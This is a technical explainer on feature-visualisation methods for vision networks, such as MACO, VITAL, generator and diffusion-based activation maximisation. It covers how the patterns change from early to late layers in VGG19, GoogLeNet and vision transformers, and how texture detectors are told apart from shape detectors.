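$$\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[a\left(\tau\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\right)\right)\right], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{photographs}}\left[\,|\mathcal{F}(\mathbf{x})|\,\right] .$$

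Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform and τ is a random transformation. The only transformations MACO uses are added noise of up to 0.1 per value and random crops that cover a quarter of the image on average. The search runs for 256 steps of NAdam, a variant of Adam, with a learning rate of 1.

Changing only the phases of an image's waves can produce a very different picture. For example, three sine waves with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and magnitudes 1, 1/3 and 1/5 add up to something close to a square wave, with a bright half, a dark half and a sharp edge between them. If the waves are cosines instead, they add up to a narrow bright spike and a narrow dark one. Fel and colleagues chose to adjust the phases because experiments on human vision have found that people recognise objects mainly by phase.

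Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the image's overall contrast, so the search can't raise the response by increasing it. It also rules out some simple patterns, such as the black and white stripes that maximise an edge filter's channel mean. Those stripes have nearly all their energy at one frequency, whereas a MACO image must contain every frequency at its average strength. The other frequencies have to appear somewhere in the picture even if the channel doesn't respond to them. To show which areas matter, Fel and colleagues average the pixel gradients over the run and make areas with small gradients transparent.

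They tested each part of the method on the class outputs of FlexiViT, another vision transformer, by removing the parts one after another. In this table, plausibility is the distance between an optimised image and the nearest photograph of its class, measured in the network's responses. FID compares the statistics of a network's responses to a set of images with those of its responses to a set of photographs. Lower values are better for both.

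| Method | Plausibility | FID | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| Without transparency | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| Also without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Also without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier method | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier method without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

In this test, MACO and the Fourier method score about the same without transformations, so fixing the magnitudes achieves little by itself. Adding crops and noise brings the images much closer to photographs but more than halves the class score.

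Fel and colleagues also tested the images on other classifiers. VGG16 assigned the intended class to 90% of the MACO images made from a ResNetV2, compared with 20% of the Fourier images. However, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, found that ResNet50 assigned the intended class to only 29% of the MACO images made from ResNet50 itself at 224×224 pixels, and to 2% at 1,024×1,024.

MACO's results also seem to depend on what it maximises. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) used it to maximise the six units that contributed most to a network's classification of a photograph. They checked whether the network gave the optimised image the same class. The top-1 accuracy was 0.92 for ResNet-50 but 0.11 for a vision transformer. The transformer's accuracy rose to 0.99 when they maximised features from a sparse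 autoencoder, a small extra network that re-expresses a layer's responses as features of which only a few are active at once. The natural spectrum was the same in both cases, so it does not guarantee that an image contains what the network uses.

Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a useful image may need to depart from the spectrum of photographs, for instance to reveal that a network relies on something unexpected. MACO would hide such a departure. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) used the same coordinates for a different objective. They searched for an image that drives the features in a network's second-to-last layer to zero, to use as neutral filler for covering parts of photographs.

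### Searching a generator's input

An image generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used one for activation maximisation in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. Both the generator *G* and the network under study stay frozen, and the search changes only the code **y**:

$$\max_{\mathbf{y}}\; a(G(\mathbf{y})) - \lambda\|\mathbf{y}\|, \qquad \lambda = 0.005 .$$

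Backpropagation carries the gradient from the unit to the image, then through the generator to the code. Ignoring the penalty, a small step changes the image by ε*JJ*ᵀ**g**, where *J* holds the derivative of each colour value with respect to each entry of the code. This is the earlier formula with *J* in place of *A*, but *J* changes with the code.

The generator had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the responses of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. Its training rewarded images that were close to the original photograph, that produced similar responses in a network, and that a second network could not distinguish from real photographs. The best code came from CaffeNet's first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 responses. At any moment, the search can therefore move the image in at most 4,096 independent directions, fewer than 3% of the 154,587 available when every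 colour value in a 227×227 image can change separately. After each step, the program clips each entry of the code to between zero and three standard deviations, as measured on photographs.

Images made with a generator look far more like photographs than those from the simpler methods, which makes it harder to tell what the unit contributed. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of those classes. The photographs in the altered classes had their quarters shuffled for one network, had their colour channels swapped for another, and were blurred for the third. With the original generator, the images for altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, while those for ordinary classes often looked normal. So the generator can produce unnatural images when an output responds to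 them, and the output must account for at least part of the structure, colour and sharpness.

Other results from the same work suggest that the generator influences the images. With a generator for codes from a convolutional layer, images for the same kind of output contained repeated fragments instead of one coherent object. The generator for fully connected codes produced poor human and animal faces, so the absence of a clear face doesn't show that a unit doesn't respond to faces. Image quality also fell for GoogLeNet and ResNet, whose designs are less like CaffeNet's. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly an image excited its unit and how recognisable the image was.

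Context is the hardest part of an image to attribute to either the network or the generator. The image for the "lawn mower" output contains grass, which Nguyen and colleagues take as a sign that the output has learned to respond to grass. But the generator also learned from photographs of lawn mowers on grass, so it may add grass to any mower. The shuffled, recoloured and blurred classes don't test this, because they keep the usual pairing of objects and backgrounds. Optimising the same output without a generator would help check it. *Feature Visualization* warns more generally that with a learned model of images, it may be unclear what came from the network under study.

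### Matching the responses to photographs

VITAL adjusts the image directly but replaces the objective. It makes the earlier layers respond as they do to a set of reference photographs, instead of making the channel respond as strongly as possible. For a class, the references are 50 random photographs of it. For a hidden channel, they are the 50 patches of training photographs with the highest channel means, at most one per photograph.

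The comparison ignores where in the image the responses occur. For each channel, the program sorts the responses to each reference and averages the sorted lists. It gives the largest value in the average as a target to the strongest position in the optimised image, the next largest to the next strongest, and so on. The mean squared difference from these targets is the quantity to minimise. Suppose a channel has four positions and the averaged list is 5, 1, 0.5 and 0:

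| Position | Response in the optimised image | Target | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 6.25 |

The strong response at position 1 can stay, but the search weakens the responses at other positions. Maximising the channel mean would reward those responses instead. VITAL therefore avoids repeating a pattern unless the reference images repeat it too.

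The references also contain things that do not affect the channel. If a channel detects beaks, for example, many of its patches may also show grass, and matching the responses would copy the grass. For hidden channels, Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each response by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the channel under study. In their example for the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the image shows a whole mushroom without relevance weighting, but only the cap and the colour of the spore print with it. The rest came from the photographs and, according to the relevance estimates, was not important to the classification.

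They report the following results for the class outputs of ResNet50. The last column shows how often CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text, picks the right class name.

| Images | Correct class, ResNet50 | FID | Correct class, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | – | – | 69.1% |
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 422.4 | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 360.7 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 35.8 | 29.9% |
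| VITAL | 99.9% | 58.8 | 66.6% |

DeepInversion is an earlier method that combines the class score with a penalty for unusual response statistics. VITAL has an advantage on the FID in this table because it is computed from ResNet50's own responses, which VITAL directly matches to those of photographs. The CLIP result is more informative because CLIP isn't used to make the images. But it measures how recognisable an image is, which may also favour VITAL because it starts from photographs of the correct class.

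A test on 90 hidden units bears more directly on what a channel responds to. Görgün and colleagues compared each unit's responses to optimised images with its responses to its 50 strongest photographs. Their score is 0.5 when neither group tends to excite the unit more, and higher when the optimised images do. VITAL scored 0.56, the Fourier method 0.31 and MACO 0.26. The Fourier method and MACO are meant to maximise the response, but their images tended to excite the units less than the best photographs did, so their searches had stopped well short of the maximum. This may be partly due to the settings, since both methods optimised small crops.

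Even with relevance weighting, a VITAL image depends heavily on its reference patches. The channel affects the image only by selecting the patches and weighting the responses. If all 50 patches share a feature by coincidence, only the relevance weights can keep it out of the image. A pattern that activates the channel but never occurs in photographs is unlikely to appear. The method also loses local detail, and participants in a user study were less confident about images for hidden units than for classes.

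### Sampling many images instead of finding one peak

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, question whether the single best image is the right target. Maximising a response *s*(**x**) minus a penalty λ*R*(**x**) is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(*s*(**x**) − λ*R*(**x**)), so every penalty can be read as an assumption about which images are likely.

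With many pixels, the most probable image can look nothing like a typical one. If 196,608 colour values are independent noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the most probable image is flat grey, with a norm of 0, but nearly every sample has a norm close to √196,608 ≈ 443.

Zhou and colleagues look for a distribution of images instead. Let *p* be the distribution of natural images. Among all distributions *q* with an average response of at least *m*, they choose the one closest to *p*, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(*q*/*p*) under *q*. If β is the Lagrange multiplier for the condition on the average response, setting the derivative to zero gives log(*q*/*p*) = β*s* + constant, and so

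$$q(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{p(\mathbf{x})\,e^{\beta s(\mathbf{x})}}{Z},$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger *m* requires a larger β. Four invented kinds of image show what β does:

| Kind of image | Response | Share at β = 0 | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated photograph | 0 | 90% | 30% | under 0.1% |
| Weak match | 2 | 9% | 22% | under 0.1% |
| Strong match | 5 | 1% | 49% | 0.1% |
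| High-frequency noise | 20 | 10⁻¹⁰% | 0.02% | 99.9% |

At β = 1, strong matches are the most common and noise is still rare. At β = 2, the exponential outweighs the tiny probability of noise, and almost every sample is noise. Adversarial patterns are therefore still possible under the formula, and β controls how likely they are relative to photographs.

In practice, *p* is a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, the sampler predicts the clean image, computes the gradient of the response to that prediction, and moves the current noisy image slightly along that gradient. This is still gradient ascent, but with a denoising step between updates.

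Zhou and colleagues tested this on DINOv3, a large vision model, using 100 features from a sparse autoencoder variant instead of single channels. They tuned each method to reach a similar response. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality. DiffExplainer steers a diffusion model through its text prompt.

| Method | Average response | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.49 |
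| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.75 |
| Diffusion sampling | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.78 |

Four human raters also found the shared theme of the sampled images clearer. Matching the responses across methods makes the comparison fairer. But the quality measures give better scores to images that look like good photographs, which a diffusion model is trained to produce, and they don't test whether the visible content caused the response. Zhou and colleagues note that their model of natural images may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. The sampler is also slower than direct optimisation and needs more memory.

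In one experiment, they guided the sampler with both a feature's response and CLIP's score for how well the image matched a fixed text prompt. Across four images, the CLIP score rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content changed substantially, while the feature's response stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. Very different pictures can therefore produce a strong response, and the image model or any added guidance determines which of them appears.

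## Reading the images from early to late layers

Plain ascent on pixels, ascent with total variation penalties and ascent in Fourier coordinates produce channel images that differ in detail but change in much the same order from layer to layer. Early layers give colours and edges, followed by simple textures, complicated repeating patterns and finally fragments of animals and objects.

### VGG16 and VGG19, block by block

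Most published descriptions cover VGG16, which has one convolutional layer fewer than VGG19 in each of the last three blocks. The general look of each block's images should carry over to VGG19, but the channel numbers do not, so channel 4 of block4_conv1 in one network has no particular relation to the same channel in the other.

| Block | Typical images |
|---|---|
| 1 | Colours, coloured edges and blobs |
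| 2 | Stripes and other patterns with a clear direction |
| 3 | Grids, spots and simple textures |
| 4 | Complex repeating patterns, some with arcs |
| 5 | Feathers, eyes and other textures found on objects |

The boundaries are approximate. In an earlier blog post, also titled *How convolutional neural networks see the world*, Chollet (2016) describes grids and spots as the stage after direction and colour, without tying them to one block. He recognises feathers and eyes only in block5_conv2 and block5_conv3. Another blog post, *Do Filters Dream of Convolutional Cats?*, shows the first 20 filters of several layers. It reports colours and textures but few shapes in block1_conv1, directional patterns in block2_conv2, and an arc in the image for the first filter of block4_conv1.

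Hand-picked channels could make any progression between layers look neat, so the selection method matters. Mahendran and Vedaldi showed the first filters of each layer instead of choosing ones with an obvious meaning, and the patterns still became much more complex with depth. Some of the late ones resembled objects or parts of objects, but most were hard to name. *PCACE* (2021) used a statistic to rank all 4,224 convolutional channels of VGG16 within their layers by relevance to the class "Egyptian cat". The images for the top five in each layer also grew more complex with depth. *Learning Shape Features and Abstractions in 3D Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports the same order for VGG16 and calls the patterns "not interpretable directly". The growth in complexity is therefore better established than any particular interpretation of a late pattern.

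Chollet also noticed that many filters look like rotated copies of each other, usually turned by 90°, even in block4_conv1. The square pixel grid may partly explain this. A 3×3 filter turned by 90° still fits the grid exactly, so a network can represent the turned version just as well. A 45° turn would put most of the weights between grid positions.

### Channels 47 and 4 of block4_conv1

*CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code* uses channel 47 of block4_conv1 in VGG19 as its example and describes the result only as "Looks like features". It names no pattern, which is common for the middle of the network, where a texture can be distinctive without resembling anything that has a name.

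For channel 4, the author judged that his image and the one in OpenAI Microscope clearly showed the same feature. Making images for every neuron can take hundreds of hours on graphics processors, so OpenAI built Microscope to let researchers look up any neuron in several much-studied vision networks. OpenAI made the images with Lucid, the library that implements the techniques from *Feature Visualization*. The 2021 program is much cruder: it takes only ten steps, uses the wrong preprocessing for VGG19 and has no regulariser apart from clamping.

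A pattern produced by only one procedure might come from the procedure itself, so agreement between two very different procedures makes the channel's weights a more likely cause. The match also suggests that both sources use the same VGG19 weights and channel numbering, because two channels picked at random from the 512 would rarely look alike.

However, the author knew in advance which two images belonged together. A blind test with more channels would be more convincing. Someone could make images for ten channels, shuffle the ten Microscope images and ask another person to match the two sets. Guessing gives one correct pair on average, so seven or eight correct pairs would be strong evidence.

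### From edges to objects in GoogLeNet

Google's announcement of *Feature Visualization* sorts GoogLeNet's images into edges, textures, patterns, parts and objects, in that order. The article's appendix shows every channel from layer 3a to layer 5b. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) covers the 1,056 channels in the first five layers, from conv2d0 to 3b, and examines their connections as well as their images.

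| Layer | What the channels appear to detect | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Colour contrasts and edges | Gabor filters (small patches of parallel stripes) |
| conv2d1 | Edges, with less dependence on exact position | "Complex" Gabor filters |
| conv2d2 | Simple shapes and textures | Lines, tiny curves, corners |
| 3a | Textures and small shapes | Curves, small circles, triangles |
| 3b | More complex textures, still local | Spirals, parted fur, object boundaries |
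| 4a | Complex patterns and some parts of objects | Bookshelves, dog eyes |
| 4b | Parts of objects, with some context | Billiard balls, trees in front of sky and ground |
| 4c | Larger parts and whole objects | Wheels, palm trees, dogs on leashes |
| 4d | More specific parts | Dog snouts, snake heads |
| 4e | Particular species and complex textures | Turtle shells, cat fur |
| 5a | Often specific objects, but harder to recognise | Candles, traffic lights |
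| 5b | Mostly "nonsensical collages" | – |

The stages overlap. Layer 3b contains early head detectors alongside simple colour detectors, and 4e still contains texture detectors. The images also become less readable at the end of the network. According to the appendix, channels in 5b no longer seem to correspond to meaningful ideas.

Chollet got a similar result with the class outputs of VGG16. He raised the probability of "sea snake" to 99.9%, but the image did not look like one. His "magpie" image resembled a magpie only in local details, perhaps feathers and a beak. His program had no regulariser and maximised the probability, so a better procedure might have produced more recognisable images.

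### How later patterns form from earlier ones

Filters beyond the first layer take other channels as their input, so they can respond to arrangements of simpler patterns.

Suppose the layer below has channels for vertical, diagonal and horizontal edges. A 3×3 filter has a weight of 1 for each of three edges that together form an arc: a vertical edge at its lower left, a diagonal edge at its upper left and a horizontal edge at its upper right. All its other weights are 0 and its bias is −1. If each edge channel responds with 1 when its edge is present, the complete arc gives 3 − 1 = 2, two of the three edges give 1, and one edge gives 0. Ascent on this unit would draw all three edges.

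Olah and colleagues found this kind of construction in GoogLeNet. In conv2d2, the images for curve detectors visibly consist of short Gabor segments, and the channels still respond moderately to incomplete curves. In 3a, a circle detector combines curves with a more primitive circle detector from the previous layer. OpenAI says that channel 447 of the later layer 4c detects cars by combining a wheel detector and a window detector from 4b, and gives this as an example of a claim that others can check with Microscope.

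Some combinations add tolerance instead of complexity. Gabor filters usually come in pairs with opposite signs. If *e* is the response of one filter before the rectifier, the other filter's response is −*e*. A channel in conv2d1 can add the two after their rectifiers:

$$\max(0, e) + \max(0, -e) = |e| .$$

The new channel responds to the edge whichever side is dark, but its optimised image may not show this. In the earlier example with a row of pixels, alternating black and white stripes maximise both the mean of max(0, *e*) and the mean of |*e*|. The two channels have the same best image, although reversing a single edge changes the response of only the max(0, *e*) channel.

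### The size of the patterns in VGG19

The receptive field limits how large a pattern can be. The formula given earlier produces these widths for VGG19, in pixels of the original image:

| Block | Distance between units | Each convolution adds | Field after first convolution | Field after last convolution | Field after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 16 |
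| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 48 | 52 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 68 | 116 | 124 |
| 5 | 16 | 32 | 156 | 252 | 268 |

The receptive field is 52 pixels wide after the third pooling layer. The first convolution in block 4 adds 2×8 = 16 pixels, which gives 68. Three more convolutions bring it to 116, and pooling adds 8, which gives 124. The first convolution in block 5 then adds 2×16 = 32, which gives 156. In VGG16, which has fewer layers, the field is 60 pixels wide at block4_conv1 and 196 at the last convolution.

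The next table shows how many separate receptive fields fit side by side in the 300-pixel image of the 2021 program.

| Layer | Width of field | Fields across the image | Fields in the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| block1_conv1 | 3 | 100 | 10,000 |
| block2_conv1 | 10 | 30 | 900 |
| block3_conv1 | 24 | 12 | 144 |
| block4_conv1 | 68 | 4 | 16 |
| block5_conv1 | 156 | 1 | 1 |
| block5_conv4 | 252 | 1 | 1 |

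These numbers explain much of how the images look, though they don't strictly limit the number of repeats, because fields overlap and a pattern may fill only the centre of its field. An image for an early channel has room for thousands of copies of a tiny pattern, which look like an even texture or a flat tint at normal size. To see the pattern itself, the viewer has to enlarge a small piece, perhaps 10 pixels wide for block 2. The appendix gives the same explanation for the tiled images in layer 3a of GoogLeNet.

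In a late layer, the copies compete for space and the border matters more. At 300 pixels, block5_conv4 has 18×18 = 324 units, but only 9 have a receptive field entirely inside the image. In block4_conv1, 841 of the 1,369 units do. With a 600-pixel image, 484 of the 1,369 units in block5_conv4 do, at about four times the computation. Maximising a single unit near the centre also avoids the competition between copies. The appendix recommends this objective for many channels from layer 4c onwards.

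The receptive field also explains why complexity can jump after a pooling step, as it does at 4a in GoogLeNet, but it does not determine what the pattern will be. A VGG19 with random weights has the same receptive fields as a trained one, so larger patterns in later layers would not be evidence of learning.

### Checking first-layer images against the weights

The first layer is the only one whose weights apply directly to pixels, so a researcher can compare its optimised images with a known answer. In VGG19, each first-layer filter has 27 weights, nine for each colour. The comparison works best for a single unit, because the channel mean fills the image with overlapping copies:

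1. Start from an image that gives one central unit a positive response.
2. Run a few steps of gradient ascent on that unit, with no blurring, random shifts or total variation penalty.
3. Subtract the starting image from the result and cut out the 3×3 patch beneath the filter.
4. Calculate the correlation between the 27 changes and the 27 weights.

As long as the rectifier stays on and no pixel reaches its limit, the gradient equals the weights at every step. The changes are then proportional to the weights and the correlation is 1.

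Clamping lowers the correlation between the image and the filter's weights. For example, suppose a filter for one colour has weights of −1, 0, 1 in the top and bottom rows and −2, 0, 2 in the middle row, with a small positive bias. The image starts at mid-grey, with every pixel at 0, and each step adds 0.1 times the gradient. After five steps, the outer rows are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and the middle row is −1, 0, 1, exactly half the weights. After ten steps with clamping, all three rows are −1, 0, 1, and the correlation falls to 0.94.

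A much lower correlation points to a mistake in the program, such as the wrong filter index or a smoothing step accidentally left on. The first layer is therefore a good place to test a program before using it on deeper layers, where there are no printed weights to check the picture against. The colour order needs a separate check, because the stored numbers can match perfectly even when the displayed picture has red and blue swapped, as in the 2021 program. That error shows only when the weights are displayed in their true colours beside the optimised patch.

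The online guide ml4a reproduces results by Zeiler and Fergus, who collected the patches of photographs that most strongly activated each first-layer filter in their network. The patches resembled the filters. For instance, the patches for a filter with a diagonal edge had strong diagonal slopes.

VGG19's 3×3 first-layer filters can detect little more than a colour or a change in one direction. The striped Gabor patterns seen in networks with larger first-layer filters need more pixels, so in VGG19 they can only appear in later layers.

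### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Vision transformers make it possible to separate the effect of composition from that of receptive field growth, because any image patch can influence any other from the first layer onwards. If the receptive field alone explained the progression, a transformer's first layer could already show large, complicated patterns.

In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), Zhu and Cangelosi visualised intermediate layers of two convolutional networks, MobileNet and ResNet50V2, and one transformer, ViT-B/16. For the transformer, they treated one position in each patch's list of numbers, combined over all patches, as a channel. They ran 1,000 optimisation steps in Fourier coordinates with random transformations.

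| Stage | MobileNet | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Layers 1–3: edges, fine textures, Gabor-like stripes | Layers 1–2: fine dots, lines and stripes |
| Next | Layers 5–8: honeycombs, grids, spirals | Layers 3–4: more structured groups |
| Latest described | Layers 9–12: fur, eyes, flower-like shapes | Layer 5: complex patterns across the whole image |

The images from ResNet50V2 changed with depth in much the same way as MobileNet's, with more coherent shapes in the deeper layers. The transformer's early layers also gave simple patterns, although their units could draw on the whole image. This suggests that composition over several layers matters even where the receptive field does not grow.

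Zhu and Cangelosi describe the transformer's images as more spread out and harder to interpret, and attribute this to its design. Some of the difference may come from the method. Fel and colleagues had found that Fourier optimisation leaves far too much fine detail in images for a transformer's class outputs, so the fine textures in the transformer's early layers may partly be an artefact. Zhu and Cangelosi also suggest that larger networks learn more abstract features. Their four networks, including InceptionV3, which they used for class outputs, range from 4.2 to 86 million weights. The largest is also the only transformer, so either its size or its design could explain the result. They compared the images by eye and did not use a network with random weights as a control.

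Ramtoula, Lajoie and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them*, did include such a control, though they studied only transformers. They compared randomly chosen units from five networks with nearly the same design but different training. All five networks usually had simple patterns in early layers and differed in later ones. Those trained to classify images (ImageNet-21K), fill in missing patches (MAE) or outline objects (SAM) seemed to respond to textures. CLIP had patterns resembling recognisable things, and DINOv2 had complex abstract shapes.

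As a control, Ramtoula and colleagues ran the same optimisation on a transformer with random weights, to confirm that the patterns came from learning. This is useful because smoothing can make almost any optimised image look organised, and a network's design can add patterns of its own, like the grid Muzellec and colleagues found in the gradients of an untrained ResNet50. Ramtoula and colleagues show the control images for visual comparison but do not measure how these differ from the others. They also used a learning rate of 1.0 for CLIP and MAE and 0.1 for the other networks, which may explain some of the differences in style.

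In the same paper, Ramtoula and colleagues also compared layers without relying on optimised images. They trained a small network to solve various tasks using only the responses from chosen layers of a ViT-B/16. The "natural" tasks mostly involve recognising things in photographs, such as flowers and pets, while the "structured" tasks involve counts, distances, positions and angles. The table gives the average accuracy.

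| Layers used | Natural tasks | Structured tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First six | 56.5% | 55.2% |
| Last six | 77.6% | 47.3% |
| All twelve | 79.3% | 56.5% |

The later layers were much more useful for recognising things, and the earlier layers for judging a scene's layout. This fits the order seen in the images, at least for this transformer.

The random-weights control is easy to repeat for VGG19, because Keras builds the network with random weights if `weights=None`. If stripes or grids also appear in the random network's images under the same settings, the network's architecture or the optimisation procedure can produce them without learning. Feathers and eyes would be much harder to explain without learning.

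### Labels such as "edge detector"

A name for a channel is a hypothesis about its behaviour on all images, based on one image or a few. Even a first-layer filter can do more than its name suggests. The filter from the clamping example, with −2, 0, 2 in its middle row, is a standard vertical edge detector. With black as −1, grey as 0 and white as 1, and leaving out the bias, its responses to several patches are:

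| Patch | Response |
|---|---|
| Vertical edge, black on the left and white on the right | 8 |
| Diagonal edge from black at the upper left to white at the lower right | 6 |
| White line down the right column, the rest grey | 4 |
| One white pixel in the middle of the right column, the rest grey | 2 |
| Horizontal edge | 0 |

The optimised image shows only an edge, but the filter also responds half as strongly to a line and a quarter as strongly to a single pixel. "Edge detector" is a fair summary of what activates it most, but leaves out these weaker responses.

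In deeper layers, a label can miss what a channel mainly detects. Olah and colleagues report that the boundary detectors in layer 3b look like additional edge or curve detectors, both in optimised images and in photographs that excite them. Their connections show that they combine several cues, including a change from fine to coarse texture. This texture cue comes from layer 3a, where *High-Low Frequency Detectors* identifies 15 channels that appear to detect fine patterns on one side and coarse ones on the other. Other channels in 3b have no good label because they respond somewhat to animal body parts but also to many other things.

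Olah and colleagues call their families of channels "ad-hoc, human defined" and are confident in only some of them. They compare an optimised image to a variable name in a program. The image is easier to remember than a number and suggests the channel's role, but it can't be relied on as a full account of what the channel does.

How an image is interpreted also depends on the viewer. Under the 2021 program's post, one reader suggested that image networks seem easy to interpret because people are so good at finding structure in pictures. The author agreed, and wondered how far people were "doing the hard work" themselves. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates the problem by comparing two VGG networks for small images, one of which had special edge-detecting neurons. In that network, images for randomly chosen channels in the last convolutional layer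 had more thin lines and less saturated colour than those from the ordinary network. This seems to fit the network's design, but the paper cautions that it is hard to know what to look for without a theory of what such images should look like.

A channel's label is testable when it predicts responses to new images. *Curve Detectors* focuses on curves because a program can easily draw new ones for such tests. If a channel detects curves, its response should change predictably as the drawn curve rotates or straightens.

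## Telling a texture channel from a shape channel

Many of the images for blocks 3 and 4 of VGG19 look like textures, but this is weak evidence that the channels detect textures. A channel that detects a single small shape can also produce a texture-like image, because repeating the shape across the image raises the channel's mean activation.

A texture detector and a shape detector differ in how a single unit responds when the pattern shifts. If a brick-wall pattern moves a few pixels, a unit that detects the texture responds as before, because its receptive field still contains bricks and mortar. A unit that detects a circle in the lower half of its receptive field stops responding when the circle moves to the upper half. A neighbouring unit in the same channel may respond instead, so the difference isn't visible in the channel mean.

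### Searching for images that differ

Cadena and colleagues took their approach from research on the visual cortex. A simple cell there responds to stripes with a certain width, angle and phase (the position of the stripes within the cell's receptive field). A complex cell also prefers a certain width and angle but responds at any phase. The standard model of a complex cell squares the outputs of two Gabor filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, and adds the results. For stripes with phase φ, the outputs are proportional to cos φ and sin φ, so the response is the same at every phase:

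$$\cos^2\varphi + \sin^2\varphi = 1 .$$

Cadena and colleagues also simulated a less exact complex cell, which combines several simple cells with different phases. It responds at more than 80% of its maximum at every phase, but slightly more strongly at one phase than at the rest. Four of six ordinary ascents ended at that phase. The result is one patch of stripes, just as for a simple cell, so the image does not show that the complex cell tolerates shifts.

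They therefore optimised a batch of images together, with the objective

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a(\mathbf{x}_i) + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(\mathbf{x}_i) + \lambda \min_{i \neq j} d(\mathbf{x}_i, \mathbf{x}_j) .$$

The first term is the sum of the unit's responses to the *n* images. In the second, *P* is the probability of an image according to PixelCNN++, a network trained to model natural images, and α = 0.0005. The third term rewards variety through *d*, the distance between the two most similar images in the batch, measured in the responses of the preceding convolutional layer.

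The minimum distance works better here than the average. Suppose a batch has six patches of stripes, three at a phase of 0° and three at 180°. The average phase difference over the 15 pairs is 108°, the same as for six phases evenly spaced at 60° intervals. The minimum difference is 0° in the first case and 60° in the second, so only the minimum is higher for the evenly spaced batch.

Each image was the size of the unit's receptive field, which is 24 pixels wide in block3_conv1 (conv3_1 in the paper's notation). Cadena and colleagues fixed the norm of every image at half the average for ImageNet patches of that size. They tried 11 values of λ, doubling from 0.02 to 20.48, and kept the largest one for which the average response stayed above 90% of the maximum. For the simulated complex cell, they set the threshold at 80%, and the chosen λ produced images with evenly spaced phases. A much larger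 λ favoured variety over response, and some images in the batch barely excited the cell.

In block3_conv1 of VGG19, the minimum distance at least doubled for all 256 channels, and rose by a factor of up to 100 for some, compared with batches optimised at λ = 0. The response fell by no more than 10%. Units in a network with the same design but random weights were much less tolerant, so the tolerance in VGG19 comes from learning.

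The factor of 100 may exaggerate how varied the images are. If ordinary ascents produce nearly identical images, the starting distance is close to zero, so even moderately varied images give a large ratio. Cadena and colleagues also chose the 90% threshold and α by looking at the images. These choices affect the comparison with random weights less, because both networks went through the same procedure.

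### The shift-invariance index

Two channels of block3_conv1 illustrate the extremes. The images for channel 13 all contain a dark grid on a lighter background, but the grid lines vary in position and angle and the background varies in colour. The images for channel 22 all have a circular feature at the same position in the lower half of the receptive field, but its size and colours vary. Cadena and colleagues call channel 13 a texture detector and channel 22 a shape detector.

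To measure the difference, they optimised a further image for each unit, twice as wide and twice as high as its receptive field. The objective was the average response to all crops of this image, where each crop is the size of the receptive field and fades out towards its edges. They then calculated

$$\text{shift-invariance index} = \frac{\text{average response to the crops}}{\text{average response to the diverse images}} .$$

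A texture detector has a high index because one pattern can fill the larger image and activate the detector at every position. A shape detector needs particular parts in particular places. Shifting the crop by a few pixels puts those parts in the wrong places, so no single image can activate the detector strongly in every crop.

One unit in block3_conv1 responds to a circular pattern at the upper right, with rays pointing to the lower left. Its individually optimised images show this pattern clearly. The larger image, optimised for all crops, looks like a field of oriented edges, without the circle or the arrangement of the rays. Cadena and colleagues point out that maximising all the crops is much like maximising a channel mean on a large image. Someone who saw only the channel image would probably call this channel an edge or texture detector.

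A second measure, the linear combination index, concerns small deformations. Cadena and colleagues took the six diverse images for a unit, averaged each of the 15 pairs pixel by pixel, and rescaled each blend to the original norm. The index is the average response to the blends divided by the average response to the six images.

A blend of two images that excite a shape detector can also excite it. Consider a detector for a top-left corner, built from one complex cell for the horizontal edge and another for the vertical edge. Each edge can have any phase. Averaging two versions of an edge with phases of 0° and 90° gives an edge with a phase of 45° and 71% of the contrast, and rescaling the blend to the original norm restores the contrast. The complex cell then responds fully, and so does the corner detector. But two grids at different angles blend into a pattern that is no longer a grid,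 so a texture detector responds less to it.

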